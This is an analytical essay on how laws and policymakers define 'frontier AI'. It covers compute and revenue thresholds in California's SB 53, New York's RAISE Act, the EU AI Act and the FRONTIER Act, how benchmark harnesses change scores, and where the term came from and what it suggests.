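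OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

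If a law covered every model that scores above 80 percent on a test like this, whether it covered Astra would depend on the harness, even though the model's weights are identical in both. The right figure depends on whether the definition is about rank or danger. To rank models, a regulator needs to test them all under the same conditions, so Astra's 62.7 percent in the standard harness is the better figure. News reports that set Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent compared scores obtained under different conditions. In the standard harness, the gap was about 55 points, rather than the 92 those reports implied. Even a common harness may handicap one company's models more than another's.

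A definition based on danger should use the higher figure. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but if a test measured how well a model could break into computers, a low score in a plain harness would not show that the model was safe, because an attacker would use whatever harness worked best. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. The company benefits from that advice, but it is sound for this purpose, at least as a minimum.

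The highest known score may not be the highest possible. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote game-specific software, including a maze solver that it extended to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It is hard to find a principled place to stop adding tools and call the result the model's own ability.

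Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this, comparing a model to a carpenter whose abilities vary with her tools. They warned that better tools could make the combination of model and tools more capable while the model stayed largely unchanged. They therefore wanted developers to reassess a released model's risks after learning something significant about its capabilities. Under that approach, a law can still use the model to decide who has duties, as long as the assessment covers the model with the best tools available.

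### Changing a model after release

Other companies can also change the model itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider (the AI Act's term for the responsible developer) only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

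This is a high threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A third of that is about 1.5 × 10^26, which would cost over $100 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the original computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burden. The Commission scaled the threshold to the original model's computation because the same change takes more computation in a larger model. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead used a fixed threshold, and would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

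The European rule has a fallback for companies that don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. If the model is classed as having systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model the size of Grok 3, that is one forty-sixth of the normal threshold, so even typical fine-tuning, at 1 percent of the original compute, would exceed it. A developer that keeps its training compute secret could therefore impose extra duties on its customers.

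A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified version. For other general-purpose models, the documentation covers only the modification and its training data. If the original developer makes the changes, they count as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer's existing duties continue. The Commission chose this broad reading partly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

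Computation is an even weaker proxy when a model is modified than when it is first trained. An outside company may greatly increase what a model can do by building a much better harness, but it never approaches the one-third threshold because it trains nothing. A small amount of fine-tuning may also remove a model's safeguards. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes. This is realistic when customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers, but much less so once anyone can download the weights.

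### Whether a model alone can be safe

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, makes a deeper objection to regulating models. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Dobbe called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. The argument comes from system safety, a branch of engineering long applied to software in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the model, its users, their procedures and the surroundings. A system can be unsafe even if its parts are reliable, since facial recognition can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. It can also be safe with unreliable parts, since pilots can cope with a wrong weather forecast if they have live measurements and the right training. Engineers therefore have to derive safety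 requirements from a particular use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Dobbe also describes a "curse of flexibility", in which developers keep adding to software because it has no physical limits, until nobody understands what it should or should not do.

If these premises are right, no test of a model alone can show that it is safe, and a certificate for frontier models would give false assurance. Anderljung and colleagues accept part of this. They write that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers can't see, since the same copywriting skill can be used for a company's internal communications or for propaganda.

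But a test can still reveal dangers even if it can't prove that a model is safe. If it shows that a model can design a pandemic pathogen, regulators have learned something important before they know who will use the model. Dobbe's premises also don't support the claim in the 2023 article that frontier models are "unsafe-by-design". If only whole systems can be safe or unsafe, a model can't be unsafe on its own. Dobbe could answer that any system inherits the risks of a part that nobody understands, but the aviation example shows that a well-designed system can tolerate an unreliable part.

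Dobbe also compares certification to the case of the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered staff to retest peanuts contaminated with salmonella until a test came back negative. Nine people died. The case is a good argument against letting a company control its own tests, but a poor one against testing the product, because the first tests had correctly found the contamination.

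The main reply to Dobbe is that some releases are irreversible. An airline can retrain its pilots if a forecasting model proves unreliable, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot add procedures to every system that strangers build with them. Running a model also costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse one than could create one. The release decision may be the last point at which a single organisation can prevent all of those uses. Thieves can take a model before its release, which is a reason to check it during development too.

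This reply is compatible with Dobbe's main premise. A former risk modeller at Britain's AI Security Institute, writing about loss of control over AI in *Engineering a Safer World*, also treats safety as a property of systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers present a "safety case", a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough, which regulators could use to check compliance. A law could require a safety case for every model above a threshold and have it cover the model's tools, safeguards and intended users as well as the model itself. Developers would still have to rely on assumptions about systems that nobody has built yet.

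Dobbe advises using simpler models, or no AI at all, in many safety-critical settings. A hospital or power company can follow that advice whether or not a regulator has examined the most capable models before release. But following it would not stop someone from using a downloaded model to attack the hospital.

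## Which companies the term covers

The phrase "frontier AI" doesn't specify which companies have duties under a law on frontier models. One company may train a model, another fine-tune it, a third rent out the chips it runs on, and thousands more build products with it. Published lists of frontier companies don't resolve the ambiguity because they name different companies.

### Who is on which list

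The first list comes from the industry: the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The board members in the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) come from the same six companies. Companies must apply to join, so one can be missing from the list because it never applied. Applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute.

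A second list comes from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The signatories were all six Forum members, xAI, Mistral, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Samsung, Naver, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

The third list, which matters most for American law, consists of companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Few developers publish their training compute, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimates from 2025.

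| Company | In the Forum, December 2025 | Signed in Seoul, May 2024 | Model above 10^26 FLOP, 2025 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes, Grok 3 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Possibly, Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | None identified |
| Mistral, Cohere, IBM, Samsung, Naver | No | Yes | None identified |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None identified |

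In 2025, Epoch AI could confidently place only one company above the American compute threshold, and that company was not a member of the industry's Frontier Model Forum. Newer models have probably added companies to the last column since then, but the three lists would still differ because the Forum chooses its members, any willing company could sign in Seoul, and the compute threshold depends only on what a company has trained.

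Sexton's list of seven leading developers includes xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, which are not in the Frontier Model Forum, and omits Amazon and Microsoft, which are. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written while the bill was under consideration, gave four examples of modern frontier models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI had no figure for o3, and none of the other three was among the models it placed above the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations. The committee may well have chosen examples that the bill did not cover.

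Counts of the companies involved are rough. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, but that figure does not show how many have legal duties. New York should soon have a better count for its own law, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires the largest developers to file a statement with an office of the state's Department of Financial Services listing their names, addresses and major owners. These developers also pay for the office's work in proportionate shares, so the office will need to identify them all.

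### How the statutes pick out a developer

California's SB 53 avoids the problem of the lists by identifying companies by the models they train. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Intended computation counts as well as computation already used, so a company is covered once it starts a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 operations.

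A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company is an affiliate if it controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A start-up that Google controlled would be large as soon as it became a frontier developer, while one in which Google held a small stake would have to exceed $500 million without counting Google's revenue.

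Large frontier developers have considerably more duties than smaller ones. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It does not have to cover the harm the model could do if misused. Only large frontier developers must write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report to the state on the risks of using their models internally.

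Legislators added the revenue test late. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that set the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September 2025, legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents. They had also dropped independent audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered.

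The test uses figures from the preceding calendar year, so it lags behind fast growth. A laboratory that earned $400 million in 2025 and $4 billion in 2026 would not count as large until 1 January 2027, even if it passed $500 million in February 2026.

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had no revenue test. Its $100 million floor applied to the cost of training the model, so a start-up that spent $150 million of its investors' money on one run would have had the same duties as Google. Developers were to estimate this cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* assumed that any run above 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million. If so, the floor would have made no difference at first. At Heim and Koessler's lower price of $7 million per 10^25 operations, $100 million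 buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so a model trained with between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations would not have been covered. The price mattered less to the fine-tuning rule. Its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $21 million even at the lower price, well above the bill's $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, but the rule applied only if the original model was itself covered.

New York also began with a test based on computing costs. According to the National Law Review, Governor Hochul negotiated replacing it with California's $500 million revenue test to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states." The legislature made the change in March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it narrowed the class of large developers. The companies most likely to have dropped out are laboratories with large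 computing bills but little revenue.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's clause on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing a penalty under that clause.

Most of the AI industry falls outside both states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers if they only host models, access them through another company's servers or build applications on them. By contrast, a company can qualify for membership in the Forum by deploying frontier models at scale.

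The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, sets thresholds for both revenue and spending. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. A "very large" one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and a licensed outside body would also have to assess it. Officials would repeat the calculation on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company would not get the year's delay it can get in California. A Commerce Department official could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

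### Five test cases

The table applies these definitions to five invented developers:

- A laboratory spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has no revenue.
- A company with $2 billion in revenue distils a leading model into a small one, using 7 × 10^24 FLOP.
- A company with $1 billion in revenue takes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^24.
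- A foreign company with $600 million in revenue publishes the weights of a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- A private university with $3 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for research.

None of them has a controlling parent company or any other model above the threshold, and only the laboratory spends at least $1 billion on AI.

| Developer | California, SB 53 | New York, as amended | FRONTIER Act, July text |
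|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without revenue | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large |
| Distiller | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fine-tuner | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Foreign open-weight developer | Large, if the law reaches it | Large, if the model is deployed or running in New York | Frontier developer, not large |
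| University | Large | Exempt if it is in New York, otherwise large | Frontier developer, not large |

SB 53 places its heavier duties on developers with high "annual gross revenues", which are not limited to income from AI, so a university's tuition fees and hospital bills count. A university above the revenue threshold would need a full safety framework for a research model, while a laboratory below it that spends far more on AI than most universities could would have to publish little more than a contact address and a list of languages. New York exempts accredited colleges in the state to the extent that they do academic research, but a university in Massachusetts whose model runs in New York gets no such exemption. The problem is still mostly theoretical, since few universities can afford a training run large enough to be covered.

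California's law is unclear about whether it covers public universities, because it applies to a "person" but doesn't define the word. New York's law defines "person" to include only nongovernmental bodies, so it excludes state universities whether or not the academic exemption applies.

The fine-tuning case depends on whose computation counts. Under all three texts, the total for a model includes "the original training run" and any fine-tuning that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. If the original run counts even when another company carried it out, the fine-tuner's total is 2.01 × 10^26 FLOP and it is a frontier developer, as is a student who spends $50 adapting the same model. But both states define a frontier developer by the computation that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the fine-tuner's own 10^24 FLOP counts. This interpretation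 is more sensible, and a court would probably prefer it to one that covered the student, but clearer wording would have been better. The European Commission does set a numerical threshold for those who modify a model, at a third of the original computation.

New York's original RAISE Act covered models made by "knowledge distillation". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the Act defined this as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The definition didn't cover reinforcement learning, so a developer could have avoided it by using the larger model to grade a smaller model's attempts. New York's legislators later replaced this wording with California's, which doesn't mention distillation or specify whether the computation spent on generating training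 text counts toward the small model's total.

New York's law and SB 53 would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy. Publishing the weights online would therefore seem to bring a model under the law once someone in New York downloads them. SB 53's definitions contain no rule about location. If the foreign company ignores both laws, an American cloud company that hosts its model does not take on its duties, because a host is not a developer. Either state would have to pursue a company that may have no office, staff or bank account in the United States.

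### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on the company. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development of broadly capable AI, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another sum, count only spending on computation, or combine the test with a compute threshold. Of the five test cases, their trigger covers only the laboratory without revenue, which every law in the table puts in its lightest class.

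One argument for regulating companies rather than models is that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many leading models at programming and mathematics but was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. A law that covers OpenAI as a company doesn't need a new definition each time a small model catches up with larger ones.

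Some dangers also have little to do with the properties of any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithm, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky release. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company that has removed dangerous biological knowledge from a very capable agent but not from a weaker model. Each may be tolerable alone, but the agent could consult the weaker model, and testing them separately would miss this. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing, supports the general point.

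Supporters of company-based rules compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. A bank's failure, however, can suddenly make a sound financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. A company-based rule also makes it less important to decide when a modified model counts as new. Instead of reporting on each new model, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training or running, and file an extra report before a risky decision.

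SB 53 already goes some way in this direction. A company falls under the law because of its frontier model, and its revenue determines whether the heavier duties apply, but those duties include protecting unreleased weights, internal governance and the internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call combining a model-based trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step.

An obvious way to escape a spending test is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such schemes, for instance by treating companies under common control as one, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. They are probably right if the law is drafted carefully. SB 53 counts affiliates that a company controls "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's definition refers only to control through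 an intermediary, so read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might correct the mistake, but a developer's lawyers would certainly notice the gap.

Spending is also a proxy, and it has some of the faults of training compute. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at $70 million, so a company could do fourteen for $980 million and stay below the $1 billion line. In practice, salaries and failed experiments would use up much of that budget, but it would still cover several such runs. $1 billion will also buy more capability every year as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to training compute rather than to proxies in general. They argue that it is becoming a worse proxy and raises technical questions that legislators can't easily answer, such as whether to count a run that crashes and restarts.

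Measuring a company's spending on AI raises two accounting problems. A company may buy chips this year and use them for four, or run the same chips for customers by day and for research at night. The FRONTIER Act addresses the first problem by counting money when a company pays or owes it, however the company treats it in its accounts. The second is harder because the bill counts spending "attributable to" AI development, so someone must decide how much of a shared cost qualifies. An advantage of the proposal is that courts and auditors have much more practice with disputes of this kind than with disputes over what counts as a training run.

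The objection that dangerous models may come from small companies is more serious, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of it. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, they write, company-based rules may not be enough, and they "do not have any very good answer" for the many developers behind the frontier. They expect strict controls on possessing such models to threaten personal liberty and to work poorly without international cooperation, so they recommend investing in defences. They still maintain that the leading companies will pose risks that nobody else does. That is a good reason to regulate those companies, but it doesn't address the distiller in the table. Legislators already face this problem, because open-weight models trail the leading closed ones in cybersecurity by only months.

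### Protecting large firms or excusing small ones

Critics say rules on frontier AI entrench the largest companies, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small competitor's revenue. If a safety framework and the staff to run it cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 25 percent for one with $20 million. But SB 53 has a revenue test that exempts the second company from this cost. Such a test removes most of the burden the critics describe, so their argument applies much better to a law with only a compute threshold than to the laws now in force.

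The lobbying over SB 53 doesn't suggest a simple plan by large companies to keep out rivals. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee warned that some of these positions might predate the latest amendments.

Large companies can still gain in less direct ways. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the Forum's six members work together on safety frameworks. A rival that later becomes large may have to address practices that its competitors wrote. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that extract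 results from their models in violation of their terms of service. They may have good security reasons, but the sharing also protects their lead, and would do so even without any state law.

The opposite complaint, that the thresholds exempt small companies, is stronger. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its developer earned $5 million last year or $5 billion. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need further legislation.

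One defence of the revenue test is that it exempts few companies that the compute threshold would otherwise cover. A single training run above 10^26 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, and many companies with that much money also have substantial revenue or a parent company that does. The exceptions are new laboratories with rich investors and no products, which could reach the frontier before they have any customers. These laboratories can afford a safety framework, but revenue is a poor way to identify them.

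Legislators could fix this without burdening ordinary start-ups by classifying a frontier developer as large if it passes either a revenue test or a spending test. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion but had no revenue would avoid the heavier duties. California has an early chance to do better, because its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027. Under the statute, the department must aim the "large" class at "well-resourced frontier developers", which describes the laboratory in the table.

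## Where the term came from and what the word suggests

Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself, regardless of how a law defines it. They argue that the AI industry coined the term to suit its own interests, and that the word has historical associations with conquest and lawlessness. The claim about the term's origin is easier to check.

### Who coined it

About two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, who works on responsible AI, complained on Twitter that the British government had let the industry set the agenda, and said that OpenAI had coined "Frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for a source. The first proper definition he could find was in the 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, only a few of whom worked at OpenAI, and the phrase seemed to be older than the proposal.

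The exchange prompted Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, to look for earlier uses. For *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (2023), she searched a news database from 2006 onwards and found the first examples in 2018, several of them from Chinese sources. That March, China Daily reported that China's science minister wanted to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". A database of academic articles returned only nine results. The earliest was a 2019 paper in which Chinese authors asked for ethical guidelines on "frontier AI applications in medicine". Another 2019 Chinese paper, on finance, listed expert systems among "frontier artificial intelligence technologies", although programmers had been building them for decades.

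These writers used "frontier" in the sense that the Oxford English Dictionary gives for the adjective, at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology. None of them meant an especially dangerous kind of model. The dictionary's earliest example, from 1955, is about guided missiles. In some of the 2018 examples, "frontier" may describe the research rather than the AI, since "frontier AI research" can mean frontier research on AI. The examples show that people were putting the words together years before the summit, but not that anyone was using them as the name of a category. Translation may explain some of the Chinese examples, because *qianyan*, a common Chinese word for "cutting-edge", often becomes "frontier" in English.

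Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues defined frontier models by rank and novelty in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, about six weeks before the 2023 proposal. The definition Ó hÉigeartaigh found was therefore not the first, though it was probably the first based on danger.

OpenAI's own preferred term was "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence. A reader's comment on *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever regretting that the company had "chosen to double down on the term AGI". The available evidence doesn't support Stilgoe's claim, although a database search can't prove that nobody at OpenAI used "frontier AI" before 2018.

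People have made a similar mistake about the origin of "hallucination." *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical analysis of the field's vocabulary, notes that popular accounts trace the term to a 2015 blog post by a founding member of OpenAI. Computer scientists had already introduced it several times, with different meanings in different subfields. In image processing, it referred to outputs that were literally false but sometimes useful.

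### How the phrase became a regulatory category

Anderljung and colleagues gave the term "frontier AI" a regulatory purpose. Their paper came out on 6 July 2023, and OpenAI published it on its website at the same time. Four days later, three of its authors summarised it in a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper's definition refers to "severe risks to public safety", while the post refers to capabilities that could "severely threaten public safety and global security".

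In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, explaining that the new name reflected the taskforce's focus. The definition in the renaming announcement matches the wording of the Centre's post, including the phrase "global security", so officials probably took it from there rather than from the paper on OpenAI's website.

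The Taskforce's definition was based on danger, but only weeks later the government defined the term for the summit by a model's rank relative to other models. By November, it was using the term in two senses.

Both companies and governments spread the term. The White House used it in July 2023 in a document on AI companies' voluntary commitments, and the Frontier Model Forum followed later that month. Schuett lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that adopted it, and also lists the British government's publications for the Bletchley and Seoul summits. US state legislators adopted it later.

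Stilgoe's broader complaint, that industry had too much influence on the agenda, doesn't depend on who coined the phrase. OpenAI employees helped write the definition based on danger, and OpenAI helped found the Frontier Model Forum. But most of the definition's authors worked elsewhere, and the government itself chose to rename its taskforce and build a summit around the term.

### The case for rejecting the word

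Gina Helfrich objects to the term itself. In 2023, the Scottish AI Summit listed Helfrich as a programme manager at the University of Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures. The full title of Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) ends with "why we should reject so-called 'frontier AI'". The paper appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics*, in a collection on the ethics of AI hype. Duarte (2024), one of the collection's editors, introduces it in *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype* and places the discussion of "frontier AI" among the papers on how hype works. That group also includes papers on describing AI as if it were human and on soundtracks that make AI seem more capable than it is.

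Rejecting a term requires a stronger argument than asking for a better definition. A critic has to show that the word misleads people, that the harm comes from the word and not just from the companies using it, that a clear definition wouldn't fix the problem, and that another name would do better.

Duarte uses "hype" for exaggeration that misrepresents what AI can do. Whether "frontier AI" fits that description depends on its meaning. The term exaggerates very little when it refers to the most advanced models, because some models are always the most advanced. When it refers to dangerous models, it implies a claim about what those models could do, which may be false. The term was still fairly restrained by the standards of 2023. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a guest editor of the collection, gives "God-like AI" and "Superintelligence" as examples of hyperbolic language, and the head of Britain's taskforce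 had used "God-like AI" in an op-ed.

A better argument is that the word misleads because it has two meanings. Nerlich compares it to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because "frontier" can mean pioneering or can point to existential risk. A company can benefit from both meanings by appearing to investors as a leader and to regulators as a firm that takes grave risks seriously. The Frontier Model Forum describes its work as making "frontier AI systems" safe and, a few lines later, as ensuring the safety of "the most advanced AI models". Maldonado reports that policymakers use "frontier models" for a small group of highly capable models that could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, a usage that also combines the two senses.

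*Strategic Polysemy* ("polysemy" means that a word has several related meanings) argues that misleading AI terms can systematically benefit powerful actors while shifting the risks onto vulnerable people. One of its examples is "bias", which can make discrimination sound like a technical fault. Although the paper argues that better communication alone is not enough, clearer language would solve much of the problem with "frontier". A speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying "the five best models" or "models that could help someone make a pathogen".

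The advantage to industry is also not evidence that industry planned it, because people who wanted stricter rules had their own reasons to use the word. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written for people trying to persuade policymakers to take extreme risks seriously, openly weighs the associations of "frontier". It notes that the word seems to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, citing John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act, but warns that using the industry's preferred term might make a speaker seem sympathetic to industry.

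### A metaphor of conquest

The same post mentions one person who associated "frontier" with American expansion and colonialism. Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier develop that association into an argument in their essay *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security.

The idea of the frontier begins with the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who in 1893 used westward expansion to explain American culture, politics and national character. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick showed how white settlers had used the idea to justify taking what they wanted and subjugating others. Sanders and Schneier call such an idea a "permission structure". It works partly because it makes the land look empty, so that taking it seems to harm nobody.

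Sanders and Schneier see the same pattern in AI. Gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land, yet could claim the minerals they found and use the water there. AI companies similarly train models on copyrighted work without knowing whether the courts will allow it. OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyans little more than a dollar an hour to process data, some of it describing murder and child abuse. Sanders and Schneier also fear that a sense of American exceptionalism will turn AI into an arms race with China, in which Americans excuse themselves from rules they expect others to follow.

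The essay gives good reasons to worry about how companies behave, but it doesn't show that the metaphor is responsible. OpenAI collected the data for the first version of ChatGPT and hired the Kenyan workers before "frontier AI" became a common policy term in mid-2023, so it can't have relied on the term to justify those decisions. Sanders and Schneier could reply that they are criticising a much older way of thinking, since people were calling the internet an "electronic frontier" decades ago. That is fair, but it makes the metaphor's effect harder to separate from the desire for profit. Uber and Airbnb, for example, had an obvious financial reason to ignore or exploit loopholes in local laws, as Sanders and Schneier accuse them of doing.

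The metaphor can also support regulation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Sanders and Schneier call the internet's most important civil liberties organisation, took its name from the same image. Their own essay compares American AI to the Wild West to argue that it needs more law. Anderljung and colleagues were arguing for regulation when they applied the word "frontier" to AI models, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "the slogan of uncontrolled AI".

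"Frontier" can refer to the American West, but in Britain it often means a border between countries. In economics, a production frontier is the most output that anyone can get from a given set of inputs. The definition of frontier AI by rank is closer to the economic sense, which has nothing to do with settlement.

A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. Talk of a frontier draws attention to the explorers and what they might find, and away from the people who already live there. In AI, those people include the writers whose work companies use for training and the workers who label the data. The 2023 definition also leaves them out, since it covers what a new model might do but not how its developer obtained the data. This doesn't show that laws built on the definition neglect harms to them. Sanders and Schneier's remedies include fair employment for data workers and a public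 alternative to corporate AI, and the merits of these remedies don't depend on whether people say "frontier".

### Whether a label changes policy

Critics and defenders of the term both tend to assume that names influence policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, argues that they do and cites two studies. Murdick and colleagues found that the definition of "AI research" affects which measures analysts use to judge which country is ahead. Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers more often define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by its resemblance to human performance. They suggested that this might lead policymakers to focus on future threats.

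The first study is good evidence that definitions affect measurements, but changing a definition is different from changing a name. The second study found a difference between two groups, but the consequences it suggests are a guess. It is equally possible that policymakers who already worry about future threats prefer definitions that mention human-like performance.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed about 300,000 words of talk about AI by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, UK and US. Four frames dominated: "Journey-Race", "Journey", "War" and "Building". "Frontier" fits the two journey frames well. Stone concludes that the public repeatedly comes to see AI as the industry does. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* similarly complains that journalists have largely let the companies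 selling AI choose the terminology. Counting frames can show how common they are, but not whether the public took them from industry or whether they changed anyone's view of a law.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of legislative staff the same bill, one version using "frontier model" and the other "covered model", and comparing how strict each group wanted the rules to be. None of the studies above did this. Psychologists have had mixed results from similar experiments on other subjects, such as describing crime to some people as a beast and to others as a virus.

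Three American measures used different names with the same compute threshold: "dual-use foundation model" in Biden's executive order, "covered model" in SB 1047 and "frontier model" in SB 53. Their coverage rules differed in other ways, but not because of the names. When a statute defines its own term, companies' legal duties depend on the definition rather than the word's connotations.

The name might still affect whether a bill passes. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on "covered models" and signed the one on "frontier models", but the second bill also had different duties and a revenue test, so nobody can tell whether the name helped. In Britain, the government said it renamed its taskforce to reflect a focus the taskforce already had, which suggests that the focus led to the name.

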